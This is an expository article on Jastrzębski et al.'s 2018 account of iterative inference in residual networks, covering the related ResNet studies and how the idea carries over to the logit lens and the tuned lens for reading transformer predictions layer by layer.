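# Iterative inference in residual networks: Jastrzębski et al. (2018) and its use in interpretability

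## Residual blocks and the idea that layers refine one estimate

Iterative inference is the idea that a run of neighbouring layers in a deep neural network works on a single representation, with each layer correcting it slightly. Layers are the successive computing steps that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". In the traditional account, every layer instead builds new and more abstract features from the ones below it, starting with edges, then shapes, then objects. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017; usually cited as 2018) gave iterative inference a mathematical form for image classifiers known as residual networks, or ResNets. Tools for reading a language model's prediction before its last layer are now based on the same idea.

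### Adding instead of replacing

In an ordinary ("plain") network, each layer replaces the previous layer's output vector, called the hidden state $h_i$, with a new vector $h_{i+1} = G_i(h_i)$. The function $G_i$ is typically a learned linear operation followed by a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, a classifier turns the hidden state into a score for each possible label.

Training such a network requires a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly moves the network's weights a small step in the opposite direction. The usual way to compare the directions of two vectors is the cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction,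 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A residual network changes one thing. Each step adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

The residual connection, or skip connection, carries $h_i$ forward unchanged. The residual block is the learned function $F_i$, usually two or three layers deep, which only has to compute a change to $h_i$.

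He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the design because plain networks got worse beyond a certain depth. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their plain 18-layer network had an error of 27.94% and their plain 34-layer network 28.54%. Overfitting was not the cause, since the deeper network also did worse on the training data. The deeper network could have done at least as well by copying the shallow one and letting the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find this solution. Residual connections make it easy for a block to pass its input through, because its layers only have to output zero. With these connections, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network reached 25.03% and beat its 18-layer counterpart by almost three percentage points. He and colleagues also trained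 networks with 152 layers on ImageNet and 1,202 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, although the 1,202-layer network did worse on test images than one with 110 layers.

A few months later the same group worked out what the addition does to the training signal. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He, Zhang and colleagues unrolled the recursion, so that the hidden state after the last block is any earlier hidden state plus a sum of block outputs:

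$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(h_i)$$

Differentiating the loss $\mathcal{L}$ through this sum gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(h_i)\right)$$

The "1" matters because it carries the gradient from the top of the network to any earlier block without passing through any weights. In a plain network, the gradient passes through a long product of matrices and can shrink or blow up along the way. The benefit is easily lost. Multiplying the skip path by 0.5 at each of 54 blocks shrinks the direct term by a factor of more than $10^{16}$. When He and colleagues halved both the skip path and the block outputs on CIFAR-10, the error rose from 6.61% to 12.35%. When they halved only the skip path, the network did not train properly.

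The 2015 paper gives reason to doubt that residual connections work by curing vanishing gradients. Its plain networks used batch normalisation, a rescaling step that kept their gradients at a healthy size, yet they still got worse with depth. *ANCRe* (2026) summarises later explanations that residual connections make gradients look less like white noise and make the loss surface smoother. More relevant here, the 2015 paper also found that layer outputs were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets, so each block tended to change its input less in networks with more blocks.

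### The puzzle of 2016

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, without retraining. Deleting a block means setting $F_i$ to zero, so the next block receives $h_i$ instead of $h_{i+1}$. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, and gave every layer the same number of channels so that removing any one layer would leave its neighbours compatible.

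On CIFAR-10, removing any layer of the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. Removing a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that downsample (shrink the image grid), and removing one of these raised the error only modestly. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet behaved similarly.

Veit and colleagues then removed many blocks at once. Error rose smoothly from about 6% in the intact network to around 20% with ten blocks removed, and was much higher with twenty removed. The network is robust in the sense that it degrades gradually. They also swapped random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions, which puts late computations before early ones, and error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

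If every layer built a new level of features, a residual network should not keep working after layers are removed or reordered. A layer trained to assemble shapes into objects should fail when the layer that finds the shapes is missing or runs after it.

### An ensemble of shallow networks

Veit and colleagues' own answer begins by writing the recursion out in full. For two blocks,

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big)$$

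In a network with two residual blocks, information can go through both blocks, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$. Removing a VGG layer cuts the only path from input to output, while removing a ResNet block leaves half of the paths intact. "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (Veit et al., 2016) therefore proposes that a ResNet resembles an ensemble, a set of many separate networks whose combined output does not depend on any one of them.

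In the 54-block network, more than 95% of these paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But when Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the input along single paths, it fell roughly exponentially with path length. Almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each training batch, so that most paths were about as long as the ones that had carried the gradient. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

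How literally should one take the ensemble? The paths are not separate networks, since they share their parameters, and because $F_1$ is nonlinear its output on a sum does not split into one piece per path. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put the idea on firmer ground with an explicit expansion. If a factor $\lambda$ scales every block, then

$$h_n = h_0 + \lambda\sum_{i} F_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(h_0)\,F_i(h_0) + \dots$$

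where $F_j'$ is the derivative of block $j$. The first sum is a real committee of $n$ members, each of them a single block applied to the original input. It also explains the deletion and shuffling results rather neatly, at least where updates are small enough for the first sum to dominate: order drops out of that sum altogether, and a deletion removes one term of many.

### One estimate, refined repeatedly

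The other answer starts from the resemblance between a ResNet and a recurrent network, which applies the same function repeatedly. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out that a ResNet whose blocks all share one set of weights is a shallow recurrent network unrolled in time. Their motive was partly biological. The main visual pathway of the primate brain has about half a dozen areas, far fewer than the 1,202 layers a ResNet can have, but each area has internal feedback and could run for several steps. On CIFAR-10, networks with shared weights kept most of the accuracy of networks without sharing, with far fewer parameters. The sharing was not quite complete, because performance generally suffered unless each time step kept its own normalisation statistics.

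Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, turned this into a general claim about what blocks compute. They objected that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a block can cope when the representation it receives changes from one subnetwork to the next. They answered that the kind of representation hardly changes. A ResNet for images has a few stages, each a series of blocks with the same dimensions. The network moves to a new level of features only between stages. Within a stage, the first block makes a rough estimate of that stage's features and the later blocks improve it. If a block is deleted, the next one receives the same features at slightly lower quality. This also fits the finding that deleting blocks that change the dimensions does more damage.

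The formal version concerns a single feature. Let $a_k$ be its value after block $k$ of a stage and $A$ the final value towards which the stage is working. Greff and colleagues require each $a_k$ to be an unbiased estimate of $A$, that is, correct on average over the inputs $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[a_k - A] = 0$$

Subtracting this condition for block $k-1$ from the one for block $k$ removes $A$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}_x[a_k - a_{k-1}] = 0$. The difference between consecutive values is the block's update, so its updates must average to zero across inputs. Suppose a feature ends the stage at 2 for one image and at 4 for another. A first block that gives 3 for both is wrong for each image but unbiased, and later blocks can move the values to 2 and 4 without changing their average.

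To test the condition, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and measured the estimation error after every block. In three of the four stages, the mean error was close to zero. In the fourth, the blocks seemed to underestimate the final values, which Greff and colleagues call a probable weak link in the architecture. In every stage, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

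This is a suggestive but weak test. Batch normalisation at the end of each block already pushes the average update towards zero, as Greff and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call the assumption reasonable "especially when using batch normalization". If the target is the stage's own last output, the error after block $k$ is essentially the sum of the remaining updates. That sum would usually shrink as fewer updates remain, even if the updates were unrelated.

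The visual evidence is more direct, though anecdotal. Greff and colleagues reproduce images by Chu, Yang and Tadinada that follow one filter through three blocks of a stage. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were three light sources and six shiny highlights. Later, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to much the same thing.

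Greff and colleagues also report a case where refinement was not enough. In a small language model, replacing plain layers with residual ones only lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 92.60 to 91.32. Highway layers, which have learned gates that can erase part of the input as well as add to it, lowered it to 79.13. They concluded that some tasks need features to be replaced rather than refined.

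The account still didn't connect refinement to the loss. The condition on $a_k$ measures distance to the stage's final representation, and a stage could converge smoothly on a representation that classifies no better than the one it started with. "Refinement" ought to mean that the answer improves. Jastrzębski and colleagues set out to define it that way by asking whether each block's update moves the hidden state against the gradient of the loss.

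### What a transformer shares with a ResNet

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have the same additive structure. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a starting vector, its embedding. Each residual block then adds the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far, and each layer takes it as input.

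ResNets apply nonlinear functions on the skip path or whenever a block reads from it, while a transformer's residual stream is a plain sum apart from a normalisation step at the start of each layer. A standard transformer also keeps the same width throughout, so in Greff and colleagues' terms it is one long stage. This arguably makes it a better candidate for iterative estimation than the image networks that inspired the idea. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) states the hypothesis for transformers in this form, citing both Greff and Jastrzębski, and treats it as compatible with the view that individual components have specialised functions.

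Some recent models replace the single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights computed for each token. *Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026) had tested this method in a model with 48 billion parameters. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

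At the top of the standard design sits the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that turns the last hidden state into a score for every item in the vocabulary. It plays the part of a ResNet's final classifier. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) writes the model's output from the standpoint of an arbitrary layer $i$, as the current hidden state plus all the updates still to come:

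$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_i + \sum_{j \ge i} F_j(h_j)\Big]\,W_U$$

Since $h_i$ has the same dimensions as the final state, one can leave out the later updates and apply the unembedding to it directly. But as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, each later update depends nonlinearly on the state before it, so the additive form alone does not guarantee that the resulting scores are meaningful, and only experiments can settle whether they are.

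## What the 2018 paper derived and measured

Applying the final classifier to an intermediate hidden state also makes it possible to tell whether a block has improved the answer, which Greff and colleagues had no way to do. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the classifier is applied directly to the hidden state $h$. At the last hidden state $h_L$, this is the network's ordinary loss. At an earlier hidden state, it is the early-exit loss, which the network would have if it skipped all its remaining blocks. Jastrzębski and colleagues count a block as refining the answer if its update lowers $\mathcal{L}$.

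### From the loss to a sum over blocks

Their derivation rests on a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. For vectors, slope times distance becomes the dot product of the gradient and the step. The last block moves the hidden state from $h_{L-1}$ to $h_{L-1} + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$, so

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})}{\partial h_{L-1}} + \mathcal{O}\big(F_{L-1}^2\big)$$

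The last term stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the update's length. The first term on the right is itself a loss at a hidden state that some block produced, so the same step applies to it. Repeating this back to any chosen $h_i$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

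The final loss is the early-exit loss at $h_i$ plus one contribution from each later block. Each contribution is the dot product of the block's update and the gradient, so it is negative when the two point more than 90 degrees apart. Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that because training lowers the final loss, it encourages blocks to make these dot products negative. Each block then takes something like a step of gradient descent, but on the hidden state of a single image instead of the network's weights.

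Jastrzębski et al. measure the effect by taking the cosine between a block's update and the gradient of the loss at the block's input. They call this "cosine loss", though "gradient alignment" is more descriptive.

To illustrate the approximation, suppose the hidden state $h$ has two components and the classifier has weights $(1, 1)$, so its score is the sum of the components. The loss for a positive example is the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$. At $h = (0.2, 0)$, the score is 0.2, the loss is 0.598 and the gradient is $(-0.45, -0.45)$. A block adds the update $(0.3, -0.1)$. Its dot product with the gradient is −0.09, so the predicted new loss is 0.508. The actual loss, at a score of 0.4, is 0.513. The gradient alignment is only −0.45 because the second component of the update raises the loss, but the loss still falls overall.

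Tripling the update leaves the cosine unchanged. The predicted loss is then 0.328 and the actual loss is 0.371, so the error grows from 0.005 to 0.043. This roughly ninefold increase is expected from a term that depends on the square of the step.

Jastrzębski and colleagues mention two connections without developing them far. One is to gradient boosting, a method that builds a predictor as a sum of small ones, each fitted to reduce the error left by the previous ones. The other concerns the network's first layer, $h_0 = Wx + b$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $W$ and $b$ would change $h_0$ by $-\eta(\|x\|^2 + 1)\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_0$. So an update that pointed exactly against the gradient would move this one image's hidden state in the same direction as a training step on the first layer.

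### How much the derivation establishes

The same algebra works without residual connections. In any network whose hidden states all have the same dimension, one can call the difference between consecutive states an "update" and write down the same sum. Residual connections make small updates easy to learn, and the first-order terms are only informative when updates are small. In a plain network, the difference between consecutive states would usually be about as large as the states themselves, and the higher-order terms could be much larger than the others.

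Training also acts only on the total change in loss across blocks. Contributions of +0.2 and −0.6 lower the loss as much as two contributions of −0.2, so a block may well make the early-exit answer worse if a later block more than makes up for it. $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ is not fixed either, since the blocks before $i$ can lower it. The verb "encourage" in the paper's title is about as strong as the derivation allows, and measurement is needed to determine whether every block reduces the loss.

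There is also a limit on how closely any block could follow the gradient, because the gradient depends on the correct label, which the block isn't given. The best it can do is follow the average gradient over all the examples that might have produced its input hidden state. If the classifier already assigns the right probabilities given that hidden state, this average is zero and no update lowers the loss to first order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks*, proved an exact version for a new block that is added to a trained network and initially outputs zero. A small training step on the new block lowers the loss if and only if the block can express some component of the average gradient. When they added blocks one at a time to ResNets on CIFAR-10, the gains disappeared once the gradients at the possible insertion points were small.

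Liu and colleagues, however, take the gradient through all the remaining blocks, whereas the 2018 derivation uses the early-exit gradient. The early-exit gradient measures how the loss would change if the classifier read a slightly altered $h_i$ directly. The backpropagated gradient, which training already computes, measures how the final loss would change if the remaining blocks processed the altered $h_i$ first. The two gradients are equal at the last hidden state but can differ at earlier ones.

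The derivation needs the early-exit gradient. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* makes this explicit by defining $\mathcal{L}$ as the final classifier followed by the loss, so $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ applies the classifier directly to the hidden state $h_i$. In a typical ResNet, the expansion therefore covers fewer blocks than the general formula implies. The classifier of the 110-layer network takes 64 channels on an 8×8 grid, while hidden states in the first stage have 16 channels on a 32×32 grid. $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ is undefined before the last stage, so the expansion covers only 18 of the 54 blocks.

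Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch for the curves that track gradient alignment during training. They recorded these only for the last stage, with the classifier applied directly to each hidden state. Their main plots of gradient alignment cover every block of every network, but they do not specify how they computed the gradient for these plots. For blocks before the last stage of a standard ResNet, they can't have used the early-exit gradient in its simple form. They presumably used the backpropagated gradient, in which case the values for those blocks are evidence for a related claim rather than the one they derived.

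### Early blocks and late blocks

The experiments used four networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the main measurements were repeated on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Two of the networks were standard designs. ResNet-110 has 54 blocks in three stages, while the wide ResNet has 12 blocks but ten times as many filters in each stage. A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image to produce one channel. Both networks have a convolution between stages that changes the dimensions of the hidden state. Jastrzębski and colleagues call this convolution a shortcut connection, which is confusing because its output replaces the old hidden state, as in a plain network, instead of being added to it.

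Jastrzębski et al. built the other two networks for comparison. The "single representation" ResNet keeps the same dimensions through all ten blocks. The "avg-pooling" ResNet has three groups of ten blocks and shrinks the image between groups by averaging neighbouring positions, which involves no learned weights. Each network has only one convolution outside its residual blocks, at the start, whereas the standard designs have three outside theirs.

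Gradient alignment was negative on average for every block in all four networks, on both training and validation images. It was more negative in later blocks, especially in the two networks with the most blocks. The result on CIFAR-100 was the same.

For the last block of ResNet-110, the cosine between the block's update and the gradient was around −0.1. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the hidden state there has 4,096 numbers and the cosine between two random vectors of that size is typically within about 0.016 of zero. But 99% of the update's squared length is at right angles to the gradient, so moving against the gradient is a consistent but small part of what this block does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* later found the same combination of consistent sign and small size in a language model.

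Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the relative size of each block's update, $\|F_i(h_i)\| / \|h_i\|$, to separate refinement from representation learning, where a block replaces its input with substantially new features. In the single-representation and avg-pooling networks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as their input, and the ratio fell steadily with depth to much smaller values in later blocks. A first-order approximation is nearly useless for updates as large as those in the first blocks, so the negative cosines there don't show that these blocks lower the loss.

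Following Veit's group, Jastrzębski and colleagues also dropped single blocks from these two trained networks and found a matching pattern. Removing one of the first blocks, especially the very first, drastically reduced accuracy, while removing most later blocks hardly affected it.

The relative update size is a rather crude measure, however. A block that added $2h_i$ to its input would score 2 without creating any new feature. The ratio can also fall while the updates stay the same length, because the hidden state grows. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found nearly this pattern in trained ResNets, where an image's successive hidden states were roughly evenly spaced along a straight line. If the hidden state starts out one step long and every block adds another step in the same direction, the relative update size goes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, even though no block makes a finer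 correction than the one before. Li and Papyan trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which accentuates the pattern, and in their 16-block network it held mainly for the later blocks. The pattern cannot explain the jump in the first block, but it makes the gentle decline afterwards weaker evidence that later blocks do a different kind of work.

Early-exit accuracy gives more direct evidence. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the classifier after each block of the last stage, and in all four networks accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. The classifier had been trained only on the final hidden state, so the intermediate states must already be in a format it can use.

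In ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet, the difference between early and late blocks was much smaller. Their first blocks changed the hidden state less, and dropping one did less damage. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute this to the convolutions between stages. A network with three convolutions on its main path can build new features there and use its residual blocks to refine them, while a network with only one has to build new features in its first residual blocks.

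This is plausible, but the four networks also differ in depth and width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. When Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced average pooling with max pooling, which keeps the largest of the neighbouring values, the measurements moved closer to those of the standard ResNet. Max pooling is nonlinear but has no weights to learn features with, so perhaps any nonlinear change to the hidden state between stages relieves the early blocks, even without extra convolutions.

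### Which images the last blocks change

If late blocks change the hidden state only slightly, they should mostly affect images near the boundary between two classes, where a small shift in the classifier's probabilities would change its answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues looked for these "borderline" examples in the last five blocks of ResNet-110, defining them as images with a probability margin below 10% at some block before the final one. Later blocks corrected a sizeable share of them. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, fell for both borderline and other images.

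The loss on training images dropped at each of these blocks. On test images it rose after the last one.

To test whether the process could continue, Jastrzębski and colleagues then applied the trained network's last block 20 more times, scaling down the updates so that the length of the hidden state changed by no more than about 2% on average. Training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001. Accuracy on the roughly 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but loss on the whole test set went up slightly. These numbers are averages over four training runs, and networks with 32, 38 and 56 layers behaved similarly.

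The gain of ten percentage points was on only 51 images, so it amounts to about five images out of a test set of 10,000. The last block's direction also remained useful beyond the number of steps the network was trained for, which is the more informative result.

The test loss is harder to interpret, since gradient alignment was negative on test images too. The paper's explanation is that the network became less confident about images it already had right, but this is hard to reconcile with the fall in entropy over the last five blocks. Another possible explanation is that the average cosine counts every image equally, while confident mistakes dominate the average loss. Raising the probability of the correct label from 99% to 99.5% lowers the loss on an image by 0.005. If the network is confidently wrong and that probability falls from 1% to 0.5%, the loss rises by 0.69, which cancels the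 gains on more than 130 correct images. ResNet-110 gets about one test image in sixteen wrong, so updates that made nearly every prediction a little more confident could have a negative average cosine and still raise the test loss.

Overfitting may also play a part. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when a residual update chosen on training data also helps on new data, in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*. A small step helps on both if the average gradients on the two sets point in broadly the same direction. When they altered hidden states directly, the agreement between the gradients predicted whether the loss on new data would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. Agreement was generally better in wider networks. A training loss as low as 0.0012 leaves little gradient to learn from, so the last block's direction could plausibly be partly specific to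 the training images.

### Using one block for many steps

A strictly iterative method applies the same function repeatedly, which Jastrzębski and colleagues regard as a fundamental requirement. An ordinary ResNet doesn't meet it because each block has its own weights. But if late blocks all do the same job, they should be able to share one set of weights.

Naive weight sharing made ResNet-110 overfit. With the top 13 blocks of each stage sharing weights, it reached 91.2% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images, better than the 87.38% of an ordinary ResNet-32, but it did worse than ResNet-32 on validation images. Jastrzębski and colleagues traced the overfitting to the start of training, when applying the same function repeatedly made the activations and gradients explode, so that the early layers dominated learning.

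To make sharing work, Jastrzębski et al. gave each step its own batch normalisation, with separate statistics and separate learned scale and shift parameters, and started the scale at 0.1. All of these changes helped, but separate statistics mattered most. The paper presents the failure of naive sharing as contrary to Liao and Poggio, although their earlier success with sharing had also depended on separate statistics.

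| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 0.57 | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared | 0.57 | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-182, shared | 0.58 | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.86 | 6.53% | 28.99% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.74 | 6.13% | 27.54% |

At about 570,000 parameters, the shared ResNet-110 beat ResNet-38 on CIFAR-10 and lost to it narrowly on CIFAR-100. Increasing the shared network from 110 to 182 layers worsened results on one dataset and improved them on the other. Sharing is therefore a reasonable way to save parameters. The ordinary ResNet-110 was still clearly better, by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and more than two on CIFAR-100, so its blocks evidently benefit from being different. Even the shared version does not quite repeat one function, because the normalisation changes at every step.

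A strict iterative method should also converge, meaning that further steps leave a good answer unchanged. Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, tested this on six 101-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They confirmed that early-exit accuracy improves smoothly within each stage and that dropping any block except the network's first does little harm. But when they applied the last block of a stage up to 16 more times, the error rate rose in all three stages. They describe no rescaling like that used in the 2018 experiment to limit the change to 2%, which probably explains much of the difference. They interpret their result to mean that a ResNet approaches its answer at a constant speed and overshoots if it keeps going. This interpretation fits the evenly spaced hidden states that Li and Papyan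 observed.

Lippl and colleagues also tried to make ResNets more iterative. Pushing the blocks of a stage towards common weights during training consistently raised the error rate. Limiting how strongly each block could respond to changes in its input made the networks converge, but also raised the error rate in nearly every case.

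## Reading a model's prediction at every layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The early-exit loss has a direct counterpart in language models. Their final classifier consists of a normalisation step and the unembedding, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the token that actually comes next. Applying the classifier to an intermediate hidden state $h_i$ produces a probability $p_i$ for every item in the vocabulary, so the early-exit loss is

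$$\mathcal{L}(h_i) = -\ln p_i(\text{correct token})$$

If the correct token has a probability of 5% at one layer and 40% at a later one, the early-exit loss falls from 3.0 to 0.9. Interpretability researchers call this way of obtaining $p_i$ the logit lens. Jastrzębski and colleagues had done the same with images, but they reported summary figures such as accuracy, whereas users of the logit lens mostly look at individual predictions.

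### The logit lens on GPT-2

The name comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A logit is the score that a vocabulary item receives before the model converts scores into probabilities. The lens computes these scores as if all later updates were zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_i) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_i]\,W_U$$

nostalgebraist applied this mainly to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test text was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came guesses with the right part of speech or tone, and then better ones. After "an aut", the guess at one point was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the model's eventual answer was usually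 already among the top candidates.

After "model with 175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the correct word was "billion". The guesses converge on the model's own answer, which may be wrong. nostalgebraist tracked this convergence by comparing each layer's distribution with the final one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence has to reach zero at the last layer, but nostalgebraist found that it fell gradually. This is related to a falling early-exit loss but is not the same.

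The input, by contrast, disappeared abruptly from the lens's predictions. Before the first layer, the hidden state is essentially the embedding of the current token, so the lens returns that token. After one layer, the distribution already resembled the final output more than the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual crossover halfway through the layers. An addendum to the post softened the claim. KL divergence depends on which distribution it is measured from, and the first jump was much smaller when measured from the input. Input tokens also often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257.

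Another test used a text that gives one meaning of "plasma" and then starts a second sentence with almost the same words, so that the obvious next word is "plasma" again. The lens showed "plasma" as the top guess for that next word only in the very last layers. But at the position where "plasma" first occurred, the word stayed unusually prominent from layer to layer. The hidden states evidently carried it in some form that later positions could retrieve, even while the lens showed other guesses.

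A matrix built for the last layer need not work on earlier ones. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate the hidden state arbitrarily at each layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training doesn't produce such a network. First, the form $x + f(x)$ keeps the hidden state in the same coordinates unless there is some reason to change them. Second, weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, encourages the network to spread a change over many layers. If the size of an update is proportional to the size of the weights, a change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1 in a single layer but only $48 \times (1/48)^2 = 1/48$ when 48 layers share it equally. The weight decay argument complements the 2018 derivation, which gives a reason for updates to point towards lower loss but not for them to be small.

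The post does not mention Jastrzębski and colleagues, although the logit lens and their 2018 paper share a premise. It draws its comparison with the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly and treats the process as refining a guess.

### Related readings of the residual stream

A close precursor to the method, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, January 2020), applied BERT's output layer to each of its hidden layers. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. On unmasked sentences from film reviews, more than 80% of the input tokens could be recovered from the intermediate layers of most BERT-type models. The contrast with GPT-2's vanishing input fits the two models' different tasks. BERT predicts the word at the current position, so for an unmasked word the input is also the right answer, while GPT-2 has to predict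 the next word.

Kao and colleagues doubted that skip connections alone explained the result, since BERT-base and BERT-large both have them but the early layers of BERT-large recovered far fewer tokens. They also ran ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer, for more layers than it was trained with. The large version still recovered about 80% of the tokens after 50 layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down the updates when they repeated a ResNet's last block. ALBERT didn't need this scaling, perhaps because it was trained with repeated weights.

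Later work broke the residual stream down into the individual additions made by each component. Elhage and colleagues treated the stream as a linear channel, which makes it possible to calculate how much a single attention head or feed-forward layer adds to a token's score. Geva and colleagues (2022) studied what feed-forward layers add. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, summarises their account as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the input activates a stored vector that raises the scores of words related to some concept. The logit lens shows the running total, and these methods show which components contributed to it. They don't by themselves establish that the contributions lower the loss.

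### Where the logit lens fails

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, collected cases where the logit lens works poorly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's predictions made little sense before layer 21 of 32. In 2021, nostalgebraist had tried to fix this by including the model's last layer in the readout, which only partly worked. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

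The lens can also be biased even when its guesses look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text and compared the averages at each layer with those at the output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. This is Greff and colleagues' condition for iterative estimation, applied to probabilities instead of features. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means, roughly, that the lens's probabilities were 16 to 32 times too low for the tokens the model typically outputs. For comparison, the bias of a small Pythia model relative to one 75 times larger was 0.0068 bits.

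A bias this large makes it hard to treat the sequence of guesses as a belief that changes with new evidence, because a rational belief shouldn't move in a direction known in advance. Someone who knew which words the lens underrates could predict, before seeing the text, that later layers would raise their probabilities.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes of the logit lens's errors. First, the lens replaces the later updates with zero, although their average may be far from zero. If every layer adds roughly the same vector whatever the input, the unembedding will depend on that vector. Second, different layers represent the same feature differently, which is called representational drift. In Pythia 12B, a few dimensions with very high variance appear at an early layer and dominate the hidden state from then on. Even with these dimensions removed, the statistics of the hidden states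 drift apart smoothly as the distance between layers grows, and they often change sharply at the last layer.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with an affine map, which is a matrix $A_i$ followed by the addition of a constant vector $b_i$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_i(h_i) = \text{LogitLens}(A_i h_i + b_i)$$

The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the coordinates of layer $i$ into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. Each layer has its own translator, while the model and its unembedding stay fixed. With GPT-2's dimensions, the matrix has 2.6 million entries, whereas learning a new unembedding would require 80 million per layer.

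Training starts from the identity map, which is equivalent to the logit lens, and minimises the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. The target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, because a translator trained on the correct token could reduce its loss by using information in the hidden state that the model never learned to use. Training takes 250 steps per lens, and a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

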